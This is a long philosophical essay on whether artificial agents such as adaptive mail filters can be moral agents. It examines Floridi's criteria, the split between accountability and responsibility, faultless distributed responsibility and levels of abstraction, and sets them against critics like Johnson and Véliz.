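Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, a computer's internal states may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if we called their internal states mental, none would be an intending to act. In her view, an intending to act arises from the agent's freedom, so her objection about intentions depends on what freedom is.

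### Could it have done otherwise?

Floridi's reply to the objection from freedom runs as follows:

1. An agent is free enough to be a moral agent if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and could have chosen differently.
2. Artificial agents are non-deterministic, and they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable, so they meet this condition.
3. Lack of freedom therefore does not exclude them.

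Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri treat this reply as another appeal to limited access. They leave out the claim about non-determinism, so their criticism doesn't address much of what Floridi says.

The claim about non-determinism fails for a different reason. Suppose Menace is a computer program that picks its moves with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, or seed, into a sequence that looks random. A player can't tell whether the program will open in a corner, on an edge or in the centre, but someone who knows the seed and the rest of the program's state can work it out. If non-determinism at the player's level amounted to freedom, the program would be free for the player but not for the person who knew its seed and state. The uncertainty comes only from what the player's level leaves out, as does most non-determinism on Floridi's own account.

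Genuine randomness would not help much either. If the program took its numbers from radioactive decay, no observer could predict its opening move, but the program would have no more control over it. Likewise, a person whose arm jerked at random would have less control over it than usual.

The condition in premise 1 is more promising, and its requirement that the agent could have acted differently doesn't rule out determinism. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism have long defended similar conditions. But it is unclear what "chosen" means. Suppose the mail filter with a threshold of three suspicious phrases bins a job offer containing exactly three. With a threshold of four it would have let the offer through, and its threshold would have been four if the user had rescued a message the week before. If having a different threshold counts as choosing differently, the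 filter meets the condition. But so does a thermostat, which would have left the heating off if someone had set it two degrees lower. If choosing means weighing alternatives, the filter doesn't choose, and Floridi needs to say what weighing alternatives involves and whether it requires a mind.

Johnson considers the suggestion that neural networks might be free because they learn to behave in ways that their programmers can't follow. She replies that nobody can know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles a human being's in the "morally relevant (and admittedly mysterious) way". This is a fair answer to someone who claims that they are alike, but it doesn't follow that computers can *never* be moral agents by themselves, as Johnson concludes. If nobody can check whether machines meet a condition, that justifies only caution, not her claim that they fail it. Floridi makes a similar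 mistake when he drops a condition because observers can't check whether an agent meets it.

Johnson's main example has a related problem. John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want her to stop, and both see a gun at hand, but only John shoots. Johnson says this is because John freely formed an intending to act. The men's beliefs and desires can't explain the difference, since they are the same. But two copies of Menace with identical beads can also make different moves. Johnson needs to explain how John's intending differs from the chance draw of a bead, but she says only that human non-determinism is somewhat mysterious.

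Véliz says that people feel no moral outrage at algorithms because algorithms, given their design and input, could not have acted otherwise. If determinism is true, the same may apply to people, given their brains and surroundings. Véliz explicitly avoids the debate about free will. Her argument is stronger when she says that moral agents respond to reasons. For example, a nurse who learns that a patient is allergic to a drug puts the syringe down. An observer can test for this kind of freedom by changing the reasons and seeing whether the behaviour changes. But a prescribing program that checks for allergies would also pass, and Véliz doesn't think passing is enough.

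### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Floridi's consequentialist counts zombies as moral agents. Véliz uses the same thought experiment to argue the opposite. Her "moral zombies" give to charity, betray their friends and protect the weak, as people do, but never feel pain, guilt or sympathy. She accepts that they could do great good and harm, but points out that hurricanes also do harm and are not agents. She thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies, though they resemble people only in some tasks.

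Véliz argues that moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires caring about something. She thinks a being without feelings can't care about anything. A robot that carries a neighbour's heavy shopping does so because it was instructed to, not because the neighbour's arms are tired. A moral agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain, but it doesn't need to have felt the same pain as the person it sympathises with, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

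The step from caring to feeling needs the most support. Véliz argues that an algorithm can pursue only a proxy for what matters morally. A programmer might tell it never to make people cry, but doctors sometimes have to vaccinate children even though it makes them cry. Many programs do have this weakness, but a moral zombie would vaccinate the child, because by definition it behaves as a person would. The example therefore shows that crude rules are poor substitutes for moral judgement, but it doesn't show that good judgement requires feeling.

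Véliz also cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. She doesn't regard them as full moral agents. They are a better example, because they suggest that intelligence alone is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths are sentient, and seem instead to lack moral emotion. Véliz replies that moral emotions depend on sentience, which is probably true of guilt as people know it. Someone who thinks a being could respond properly to moral reasons without emotion will still not accept her conclusion.

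Jen Semler defends a view of this kind. According to MINT's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of her paper, she argues that action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding do not require consciousness. If she is right, Himma and Véliz are wrong to make consciousness or sentience a condition of moral agency. But her argument does little to show that the mail filter is a moral agent, because the filter meets Floridi's criteria without having moral concepts or moral understanding. Moral agency could require much more than Floridi's criteria even if it does not require consciousness.

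### How much of the dispute is about a word

Floridi and his critics disagree partly about how to use the phrase "moral agent". They agree that programs can do serious harm, that people should examine how programs behave, and that blaming a present-day program is pointless. Johnson calls computers "moral entities" because their makers build purposes into them and those purposes make a moral difference. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri say that a program can have a moral role without being a moral agent, and give the example of a lending algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination. Floridi would call a suitably adaptable version of the same program a moral agent, though not a responsible one.

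Johnson describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, puts a worm into them, and learns from each attempt. She holds that it still learns as its programmers designed it to, and that designer, program and user therefore act together. If the designer can't predict what the program will do, that only means the designer took a risk. She compares the program to a landmine that kills a child years after a war, a death nobody intended, though people designed and placed the mine. Floridi, by contrast, treats a program that changes its own rules as a source of evil in its own right.

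Johnson seems right that a program's ability to learn doesn't break its connection to its designer, who may have been reckless in releasing it. But this doesn't show that the program can't also be a source of the harm. A pupil is still the one who acts, even if the teacher shares the blame. Johnson would answer that the pupil can intend to act and the program can't, so the argument again depends on her first condition.

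The critics also disagree among themselves about future machines. Himma thinks machine moral agency depends on whether machines can be conscious. Véliz allows that robots might one day have their own desires and values if they become sentient. Johnson rules out independent moral agency for computers altogether. They would therefore judge a conscious machine differently, even if they agreed on terminology.

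Floridi and his critics also disagree substantively about what counts as evil. If H kills a patient out of malice and W kills another through a procedure it has learnt, Floridi says that both have done evil, although only H may be to blame. Many critics would say that H has committed a wrong and W has malfunctioned. Floridi's grouping is useful to a hospital trying to prevent further deaths, because the hospital has to stop both H and W. The critics' distinction matters more to the patients' families, because H's victim suffered ill will as well as injury.

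## Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders thought the only strong objection to their theory was that nobody can sensibly blame a machine, even when a family has lost someone in hospital and wants somebody to blame. Floridi's 2014 chapter restates the objection as a fourth condition for moral agency. Besides being interactive, autonomous and adaptable, a moral agent must be something people could in principle put on trial. A mail filter, unlike a human, can't meet this condition, so by this standard it is only a cause of harm, like a loose roof tile.

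Some philosophers make responsibility part of the definition of moral agency. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby define a moral agent as one that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. Such an agent must produce the right results for the right reasons and by the right means.

Floridi distinguishes blame that is unfair from blame that makes no sense. It is unfair to blame a nurse for giving the wrong drug if the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, but it makes no sense to blame the syringe. The objection is that blaming a program is like blaming the syringe. Floridi agrees that nobody should blame a program, but denies that this settles whether it is a moral agent.

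### Finding the source and judging it

Floridi thinks it is too quick to reply that the objector has confused identifying the source of an action with evaluating it. The two do differ, since investigators can establish who gave an injection before anyone asks whether that person deserves punishment. But the objector may know this and still see no point in calling something a moral agent if nobody can then judge it.

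Floridi argues that people can say how an agent ought to behave, and act to change it, without asking what it deserves. He rejects the idea that there is no point in making moral prescriptions for an agent that isn't responsible for its actions. That idea assumes that every moral prescription comes down to deciding who is responsible, which he calls a "juridical fallacy".

He adds that praise and blame serve human purposes, such as education and religion, so our reluctance to blame programs is at most weak evidence about what programs are. When a program causes evil, people re-engineer it, which he says no more punishes the program than building higher banks punishes a river.

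The river is an awkward comparison for Floridi. People identify a river as the source of a flood and take steps to prevent another without blaming it, yet nobody wants to call the river a moral agent. Floridi is right that moral thinking includes more than trials. But since people can deal with rivers this way, being able to deal with programs the same way doesn't show that programs are moral agents.

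Floridi also argues that the objection shifts the question from what an agent did to what others may do to it. When a court blames a nurse, for example, she is the recipient of the court's action. This is partly true, since whether to punish her may depend on whether punishment would do any good. But whether she deserves punishment depends on what she did and why, which is still a question about her as an agent.

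### A small child, a rescue dog and Oedipus

Floridi supports the split between accountability and responsibility with three cases. In one, good parents tell a toddler that it was wrong to bite her brother, long before anyone could hold her responsible. Floridi concludes that they regard her as the source of a moral action. But the parents are teaching her to become responsible, partly by treating her as though she already were, and that reason doesn't apply to a mail filter. Parthemore and Whitby say that it can be appropriate, and sometimes a duty, to treat something to a limited extent *as if* it were a moral agent when it isn't one. They are mainly concerned with artefacts, but the description fits the toddler well.

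Floridi turns to search-and-rescue dogs because he expects some readers to reject the example of children, who will grow up to be responsible agents. A dog will never become responsible for anything. When it finds a missing walker, people thank and reward it, but for the dog the search is a game. Floridi says that the dog is still a main player in a moral situation, and therefore a moral agent.

The dog is Floridi's best case, because most people would happily say that it saved the walker's life. They may be less willing to call its action morally good, rather than very fortunate for the walker. An avalanche beacon, the small radio transmitter that skiers wear, also saves lives, but Floridi can exclude it because, unlike the dog, it doesn't learn. Yet people seem to admire the dog less for its ability to learn than for its eagerness and apparent affection, which a mail filter doesn't have.

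Oedipus killed his father and married his mother, although he had tried to avoid both. Floridi calls him a moral agent without responsibility, and defines the tragic as the tension between his accountability for the evil and his lack of responsibility for it. But Oedipus escapes blame because he didn't know who his parents were. That makes blaming him unfair but not senseless, and Floridi had already set unfair blame aside as irrelevant to the objection. The objector requires only that people could *in principle* hold an agent responsible. Oedipus meets that requirement because he was an adult who could have stood trial for other acts.

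His case shows that an agent can be the source of a particular evil without being to blame for it, but it doesn't show that something that could never be blamed for anything can be a moral agent. The toddler and the dog are relevant to that question, but both have wants and feelings, so at most they support moral agency without responsibility, not moral agency without a mind.

### Being the source and having to answer

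In Floridi's sense, accountability is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also have had the right intentional states. Ordinarily, being accountable means more than being the source of a harm. Véliz follows the philosopher Gary Watson, for whom an accountable agent is morally responsible in a way that makes it answerable to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Nissenbaum and Kuflik treat accountability, or answerability, as a crucial aspect of responsibility. Someone who is accountable in this sense has to explain their conduct to people entitled to ask about it, and may have to apologise or pay. They need not have been the source of the harm, since a minister, for example, may have to answer to parliament for a blunder by an official she has never met.

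In Floridi's sense, an agent is accountable for what it caused. Ordinary accountability also requires somebody to whom the agent must answer. Suppose the mail filter bins a job offer. On Floridi's definition, the filter is accountable once somebody shows that it was the source. The user still has nobody to explain why three suspicious phrases were enough to bin a message, or to compensate her for the lost job. The filter might keep a log of its decisions, which would help an investigator, but a person would still have to judge whether those decisions were reasonable.

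*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises the question of what goods praise and blame provide, and what happens to them when artificial agents are involved. In the job offer case, these goods might include an explanation and some assurance about the future, but identifying the filter as the source provides neither.

Floridi argued that one can't always find a human to hold accountable for what software does, and offered the accountability of artificial agents as the solution. But people who look for an accountable human usually already know which program failed and want somebody to answer for it, which weakens his claim to have solved a practical problem. Floridi also discusses Daniel Dennett's question of who is to blame when HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, kills. He concludes that HAL is accountable but not responsible, if it meets the criteria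 for agency, which in his terms identifies the killer but leaves open who is to blame.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) complain that Floridi's criteria widen the class of moral agents but dilute the concept's moral content. The complaint seems to apply even more clearly to "accountability". Floridi could avoid much of this problem by calling the filter a "moral source" instead. His argument would still hold, and nobody would expect the filter to answer for anything.

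### Repair, quarantine and deletion

Floridi concludes from his account that people can censure an artificial agent directly instead of looking for its creator. He matches three ways of censuring people with three ways of censuring programs. The last column of this table extends his scheme to companies, which he also counts as artificial agents.

| Severity | Person | Program | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
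| Mild | Social disapproval, to monitor and change behaviour | Monitoring and modification | An order to change its procedures |
| Serious | Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Suspension of its licence |
| Final | Execution | Deletion without a backup | Dissolution |

Floridi points out that antivirus software already does something similar. When it finds an infected file, it may notify the user, or repair, quarantine or delete the file. He suggests that society may eventually need organisations to police artificial agents, as it has police and courts for people.

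The antivirus example also shows that these measures don't depend on agency, since an infected file need not be an agent. A hospital would disconnect a faulty pump for the same reason that it would disconnect W. Adaptability makes some practical difference, because a repaired pump normally stays repaired, but a program that learns may relearn the same bad behavior from the same users. Whoever modifies the program must therefore also keep monitoring it. This is a good reason to have special procedures for programs that learn, whether or not anyone calls them moral agents.

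Artificial agents are harder to compare with people because they can be copied. If a thousand users run the same filter, each copy may have learnt different rules, and deleting one does not change the others. When the fault lies in the learning procedure they share, somebody has to change every copy, and often only the supplier can. A policy of dealing with the agent directly then depends on action by the firm that made it.

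Deleting the program without a backup can also destroy evidence. Anyone who wanted the supplier to explain a patient's death would need to know what state the program was in at the time. It would be safer to isolate the program and give investigators a copy before deciding whether to delete it.

### A professional code for programs

Floridi also asks whether a code of ethics for computing professionals could apply to programs. He compares this with the Elo system in chess, which can rate human and artificial players on the same scale. His test case is the code the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in October 1992. It contains 24 imperatives: eight general, eight for professionals, six for leaders of organisations and two about compliance.

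Floridi finds that all eight general imperatives and seven of the eight professional ones make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and he isn't sure one can reasonably expect this of human engineers either.

Some of the imperatives transfer easily to programs. The code tells members to use computing resources only when they have authorisation, and an access log can show whether a program has complied. The requirement to be honest transfers less well, because a filter that reports the wrong number of blocked messages has made an error rather than told a lie. The code also tells members to honour their assigned responsibilities, which is a strange requirement for a program because it can't be responsible.

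One can replace these duties with requirements on behaviour, such as reporting accurate numbers and completing assigned tasks. Floridi suggests something like this when he says that the general imperatives might be part of a program's specification. But a specification is written for the people who build the program. If the filter reports accurate numbers, its engineers have followed the code of ethics, and saying that the filter has followed it too adds little.

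The last two imperatives ask members to uphold and promote the code, and to treat violations as inconsistent with membership. Floridi notes that expelling a program would require a list of member agents, and wonders whether a person, a committee or another program would maintain it. Such a list could warn users about bad programs, as a register of unsafe products does, but it couldn't deter the programs. A doctor fears being struck off because she would lose her income and standing, which a mail filter doesn't have.

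### Whether the split excuses designers and firms

If a program can be accountable for a harm, its makers may be tempted to blame the program. Critics could point out that a company's lawyer might cite some of the advantages Floridi claims for his theory. He says that people will be less likely to assign responsibility at any cost, that they can stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual, and that the development of artificial agents will be free from the limits of the older view.

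Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, examined three accounts of technology and agency, those of Floridi, Johnson and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. In an earlier paper in German, Fritz and Brandt (2019) had concluded that calling technology an agent or a moral agent is unconvincing both as description and as ethics. They argued that people who talk this way accept that responsibility within complex relationships will remain unclear, or at least not clear enough. They therefore wanted to restrict moral agency to human beings.

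This warning seems reasonable, but investigators sometimes need to say that a harm came from what a program had learnt, and not from anything its designers chose. They could say this without the word "agent", but reserving that word for people may encourage them to look for a human decision where there was none. Responsibility can also be just as unclear when everyone involved is human, as many accident inquiries have found.

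In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) make a related argument about recent AI systems, drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than existing inside an individual, and that whether something has it can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. Floridi could accept much of that, since he also makes agency depend on how somebody describes a system. But Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is inseparable from social accountability, so they could not accept an agent that answers to nobody.

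They also point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from developers to the models. This is a good reason to check who benefits when a firm describes its product as an agent, even though the incentive doesn't show that the description is false. The reason is stronger if the firm also calls the product "accountable" and relies on the public to understand that word in its ordinary sense.

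Floridi's definitions do not absolve the firm. A program can be the source of a harm while its designer is responsible for having released it, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* is among the works that would hold some designers fully responsible. Floridi says that the creators of artificial agents have a special responsibility, like that of a demiurge, a god who makes a world. He calls the resulting ethics one of "creative stewardship".

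Yet the firm isn't responsible under his definitions either. He requires the right intentional states for responsibility. The usual conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also require that a person had some control over the outcome and could consider the possible consequences. If a program changed through use, its maker may be able to say that it met none of these conditions for the harm in question. The program can't be responsible and, in that case, the maker isn't either, so the victim is left with the "utterly gratuitous" evil that Floridi and Sanders described in 2001. The theory needs a further principle to close this gap.

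### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes an account of responsibility for what he calls distributed moral actions, in which several agents do things that are morally neutral in themselves but together cause good or evil. The agents may be people, programs, or groups of people who work through software. For example, hundreds of drivers might follow an app's advice to take the same side street and together block an ambulance.

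Floridi explains why an ethics of intentions has difficulty with such cases. If Alice means to cause a, Bob means to cause b, and a and b together cause C, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause C. Each driver meant only to get home. If people can be responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for delaying the ambulance.

He proposes to start from the patient instead. To illustrate this, he imagines a simple machine with four states, one of them evil, two neutral and one good. An observer who sees the machine move to the evil state can say that things have got worse, without knowing who caused the change or why. Floridi then assigns responsibility in five steps:

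1. Identify the distributed action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the action.
5. Repeat these steps until the result is satisfactory.

Step 3 resembles strict liability in law, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. An agent is exempt if it shows that it was not involved. Some forms of collective responsibility, by contrast, hold a whole group responsible even when most of its members did nothing. Floridi also wants the rule to be common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on. This gives them a reason to restrain themselves and one another.

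The scheme addresses much of the worry about firms. The filter's supplier is part of the network that lost the job offer, and the user doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

Floridi's 2016 position is hard to combine with the 2014 split, under which an agent could be the source of an evil without being open to blame. He now says that agents who are causally accountable for a state of affairs are therefore morally answerable for it, meaning open to praise or blame. He applies this to agents that are autonomous, interactive and able to learn, and says that some artificial agents qualify. Taken literally, this makes a filter that meets these conditions as fully responsible as its supplier, although Floridi had said that it would be ridiculous to blame a program.

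Floridi says this kind of responsibility is meant to prevent evil, not to punish anyone. On that view, holding a mail filter responsible would amount to modifying it. But common knowledge of a rule can't restrain a filter that doesn't know the rule, so the preventive part of the scheme works only on people and organisations. Floridi mentions Wikipedia, where bots made about 15% of all edits in 2014, as an example of people and programs acting together. He leaves the question of who is responsible for the bots' mistakes to another paper.

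### Equal shares, cyclists and boats

Floridi takes the name for his method, back propagation, from the training of neural networks. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes each one according to how much it affects the error. Suppose that a very small network has the output

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and that the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1. A small change to w₁ alters the output three times as much as the same change to w₂, so training corrects w₁ three times as much. If x₂ were 0, training would leave w₂ alone. Real back propagation therefore distributes the correction unequally, whereas step 3 assigns the full amount to everyone. The analogy would better support a scheme in which an agent's responsibility depended on how much difference it could have made.

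Two Dutch court cases support the same conclusion. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast entirely responsible, because each could very easily have corrected the situation. In 1931 it had ruled on a case from the river Merwede, where at most three boats could moor side by side and a fourth had joined them. It held only the fourth boat responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others.

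Floridi uses these cases to show that his default is workable and that applying it takes judgement. But both rulings depend on who could easily have corrected the problem, so neither supports blaming somebody who couldn't have done anything about it. The 1948 ruling is also not a clear example of responsibility without fault, because a cyclist who could have dropped back and didn't is at least slightly at fault.

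Floridi accepts that result in some cases. He calls it tragic, and cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when these are due to bad luck. In other cases, he thinks common knowledge of the rule makes up for some of the unfairness. This is more convincing for cyclists than for people who use software. A cyclist only has to count to three to apply the rule, but somebody who marks an advert as unwanted can hardly foresee that the filter will later discard a job offer. Floridi also admits that a successful executive can oppose an immoral policy more easily than a young employee can.

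He discusses the danger that his scheme will make people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs in case a third joined them, while reckless cyclists might rely on everyone else's care. He proposes several remedies, including extra penalties for reckless individuals and responsibility in proportion to an agent's ability to avoid the harm. The proportional rule would make the filter's supplier much more responsible than its user, which seems right. But if courts applied it generally, it would largely replace the equal shares in step 3.

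Identifying the network in step 2 may also be difficult. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) points out that automated cars often come from complex networks of developers with no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to settle in advance who is in command. Floridi's default doesn't require finding a commander, but somebody must still decide how far the network extends. For example, the person who wrote the job offer, with its three suspicious phrases, also helped to cause the loss.

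*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) suggests giving different agents different kinds of responsibility. If an autonomous weapon violates the principles of just war, the company that designed it might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it might lose the chance of promotion. Criminal liability could fall on somebody else. Applied to the mail filter, this approach could make the supplier pay for the lost job offer and require a manager who ignored complaints to explain why, without treating the user who corrected the filter as equally responsible for her own loss.

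## The objection that choosing the level makes agency arbitrary

Floridi's views on accountability and censure apply to a mail filter only if the filter is an agent. By his criteria, a filter that learns is an agent at a level of abstraction that shows only the mail, but not at one that also shows the code. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the filter counts as an agent depends on which level somebody chooses. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri include this dependence among the serious challenges to his theory.

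The objection can be set out in five steps.

1. Whether a system is an agent depends on the level at which somebody describes it.
2. Some systems are agents at one accurate level and not at another.
3. Nothing in the system itself makes either level the right one.
4. Whether such a system counts as an agent therefore depends on somebody's choice.
5. Nothing limits that choice, so the answer is arbitrary.

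Floridi can accept the first four steps, so the dispute is about step 5. He could hardly reject step 3, because he thinks that levels belong to descriptions and not to reality. He says that Menace, the matchbox machine, is an agent at one level but not at another, "equally natural" one. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas denies that any level is natural.

People who call the choice arbitrary may mean different things. They may mean that any answer is as good as any other, which is a charge of relativism. They may mean that a thing looks like an agent only to people who don't know how it works. Or they may suspect that people will choose whichever level suits them. A vendor, for example, might hide a filter's code and then call the filter an agent.

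### Choosing a level for a purpose

Floridi answers the charge of relativism by saying that people can compare and rank levels by criteria such as how well a level coheres with others, how fully it uses the same data, and how far it meets its users' explanatory and predictive needs. A level made up of supplier, quantity and price is good for ordering wine but useless for judging its taste, whatever anyone's opinion. Analyses at the same level are even easier to compare. If two people record which messages a filter bins and disagree about whether its behaviour has changed, at least one of them is wrong.

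Agency is relative to a level of abstraction in the way that left and right are relative to the direction a person is facing. That doesn't make it a matter of opinion whether the station is on the person's left. Likewise, a filter that is adaptable at the user's level is adaptable at that level for everyone, including its designer.

Floridi also considers a deeper kind of relativism. The philosopher Donald Davidson had attacked the idea that communities could be trapped inside "conceptual schemes" that can't be translated into one another. Floridi thinks levels can be untranslatable, since information about a wine's price and supplier doesn't reveal its taste. But he denies that people are trapped in them. Unlike a thermometer, whose level is built in, a person can replace observables one by one or combine two levels into a larger one. For example, a judge who has heard the user's account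 of a filter can also hear the engineer's.

These replies show that some levels are better than others for a given purpose, but Floridi doesn't explain how to rank the purposes. He also doesn't explain why some levels, such as everyday psychology, seem privileged. That matters because people normally use everyday psychology to decide who is an agent.

### Consistent levels with opposite verdicts

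A gradient of abstractions links several levels and keeps their descriptions consistent, but the same system can still count as an agent at one level and not at another, as a small example shows.

Take the mail filter whose threshold starts at three suspicious phrases and rises by one with each message that its user rescues from the bin. Let s be the number of suspicious phrases in a message, and let d be the filter's decision, either "bin" or "pass". The higher level includes s and d, and also shows the user's rescues as input. Its behaviour permits every combination except binning a message with fewer than three suspicious phrases:

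p(s, d): if d = bin, then s ≥ 3

The lower level adds the threshold, k, and has this behaviour:

q(s, d, k): k ≥ 3, and d = bin exactly when s ≥ k

The relation between the levels pairs observations that agree on everything except k, which the higher level leaves out. Whenever q holds and the filter bins a message, s ≥ k and k ≥ 3, so s ≥ 3 and p holds. If the filter passes the message, p holds automatically. Everything the lower level permits therefore corresponds to something the higher level permits, as Floridi requires.

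Suppose two messages arrive, each with exactly three suspicious phrases. The filter bins the first, the user rescues it, and the filter then passes the second. At the higher level, the filter's rule has changed, so the filter is adaptable. At the lower level, only k has changed, so by Floridi's reasoning about Menace the filter is not adaptable.

The consistency condition can't prevent this because it restricts which combinations of values are possible, while adaptability depends on whether the rule for moving between states changes. A system that is interactive at one level remains interactive at a lower level that only adds observables, but it may not remain autonomous.

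A user who kept a tally of her rescues could learn to predict the filter without seeing its code, because k is always three plus the number of rescues. If she added the tally to the higher level, the filter would stop being adaptable there too. But she might know the tally and leave it out because she didn't need it. The filter's designer can also describe it by its mail alone, and at that level it is adaptable however much the designer knows. Agency at a level therefore depends on what the description omits, whether or not the describer knows it.

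For the same reason, a vendor can't make software an agent just by hiding its code. Hiding the code prevents users from adopting the lower level, but it doesn't change the verdict at either level. The software becomes an agent only if we also accept Floridi's further claim that the *appropriate* level for closed software leaves out the code.

### Whether moral purposes pick out one level

If we rank levels by purpose, perhaps ethics has a purpose that selects one of them. Suppose the user marks a newsletter as not spam, which raises the filter's threshold, k, to 4. A week later, a fraudulent message with three suspicious phrases gets through, and she loses her savings. Several people now have a moral reason to describe the filter.

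| Purpose | What the description must include | Is the filter adaptable at that level? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning other users that the filter's habits change | Messages received and binned, and rescues, over several weeks | Yes |
| Finding out why this message got through | The same, with the threshold and the rule for raising it | No |
| Judging whether the supplier was careless | The threshold and its rule, and what the supplier tested and could foresee | No |
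| Deciding who should bear the loss | The contract, the size of the loss, and who could have prevented it | These observables don't settle it |

Moral purposes evidently pick out more than one level, and those levels lead to different verdicts. The investigation into the fraudulent message is especially awkward for Floridi, who equates being accountable for a harm with being its source. To show that the harm came from what the filter had learnt, and not from the setting it was sold with, an investigator would look up the threshold and find that it had moved from 3 to 4. But once the threshold is among the observables, the filter is no longer adaptable, and so no longer an agent. The best evidence that the filter was the source of the harm therefore comes from a level at which it can't be accountable.

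Floridi could avoid this by defining agency relative to a gradient of levels instead of a single level. The filter would count as adaptable if its rule changed at the higher level and we could see at the lower level how interactions had produced the change. Finding the mechanism would help to confirm that the filter had learnt something. But a vending machine that counts its sales and raises its prices accordingly would also be adaptable, even if its counter were visible.

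### The user's level and the designer's

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use the method of levels against the conclusion that Floridi and Sanders drew from it. They contrast the user's view of a program (LoA1) with the designer's view (LoA2). Floridi uses the same labels for different levels. They credit Floridi and Sanders with defining autonomy, accountability and responsibility, but think the pair neglected questions that designers need to answer, such as whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer from responsibility.

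To answer this, they consider programs that run on tables, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A mail filter with an unmodifiable table, for example, would always treat the same phrases in the same way. With a modifiable table, it might change its threshold but not its list of suspicious phrases. With a fully modifiable one, it might rewrite anything, including the instructions for rewriting.

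Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf hold the designer fully responsible when the table is unmodifiable. They conclude that the designer still has strong moral responsibility for a program with a fully modifiable table, even when it is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*" (the asterisks presumably mark special senses of these words for machines) and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

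This seems right, because someone who gives a program the power to rewrite itself has made that decision regardless of the level at which other people later describe the program. If so, a vendor gains no moral excuse by persuading its customers to describe a filter as an agent.

Still, "strong" responsibility may be less than the full responsibility that goes with an unmodifiable table. If so, the reason is presumably that a self-modifying program can come to do things its designer neither wrote nor foresaw. That depends on how much of its table the program can change, and the vendor does not alter this by publishing or hiding the code. The program's capacity to change its table is a better guide to its designer's responsibility than whether it is adaptable at its users' level of abstraction.

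### A person described neuron by neuron

Floridi's reasoning about open code seems to apply to people as well. A level of abstraction could include the strength of every connection in a cook's brain and a fixed law for how activity changes those strengths. If the cook burns a hand on a pan and uses a cloth the next time, an observer in the kitchen would say that the cook now follows a different rule. At the neural level, some connections have changed but the law has not, so the cook is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent, at that level.

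Random events in the brain would not preserve the cook's agency, since Menace chooses its moves by chance even at the level where Floridi denies that it is adaptable. Floridi could reply that nobody has a complete neural description of a person, and perhaps nobody ever will, since he doubts whether the mind can be studied at ever finer levels. But then people would keep their agency at every available level only because neuroscience was incomplete, much as a filter keeps its agency at every level available to users while its code is secret.

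Floridi could more simply accept that people are not agents at the neural level and say that this makes it the wrong level for ethics. He does say that the right level for analysing moral agency must accommodate the fact that human beings are standard moral agents, which rules out any level at which every human fails to qualify as an agent. If machines should be judged at a similar degree of detail, the level that shows all of a filter's code is unsuitable too.

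This is probably his best answer to the charge of arbitrariness. He ties the choice of level to a judgement that almost everyone shares, and he objects to comparisons in which people look inside the program but not inside the person. However, it is hard to compare the two at the same level, because the variables in a program have no exact counterparts in a brain. "The same level" can then only mean a similar amount of detail, which is looser than the same set of observables.

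The requirement that humans count as moral agents also excludes too few levels. Humans still qualify at a level that includes whether an agent understood what it was doing or meant any harm, but the mail filter does not. Floridi prefers to add only the observables he needs to distinguish a person from an earthquake. His critics would add more, because they think those few observables miss what makes a person a moral agent. Both choices meet the requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

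### The people a level leaves out

The suspicion that a level of abstraction may serve somebody's interests is harder to answer, because an accurate, openly stated description can be useful to the person who chose it and still leave out what matters to others. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) credit Floridi and Sanders with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for people, but object to levels that obscure the humans behind those systems.

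In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio went further and argued that we must treat all the human actors in an AI project as part of AI. These actors include researchers and the people who decide to launch a system, set up the institutions in which it operates, or monitor, maintain and intervene in it. Johnson and Verdicchio would also make the ethical question more specific by asking what social consequences follow from having a machine perform a given task.

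For the filter that let the fraud through, this description would include the manager who put the filter on sale and the staff who read the complaints. Floridi could accept this description, and since he already counts companies as agents, he might count the people and software together as an agent too. But his method doesn't require anyone to describe the filter this way. A supplier could state its level openly, satisfy the consistency condition, and leave out all its employees.

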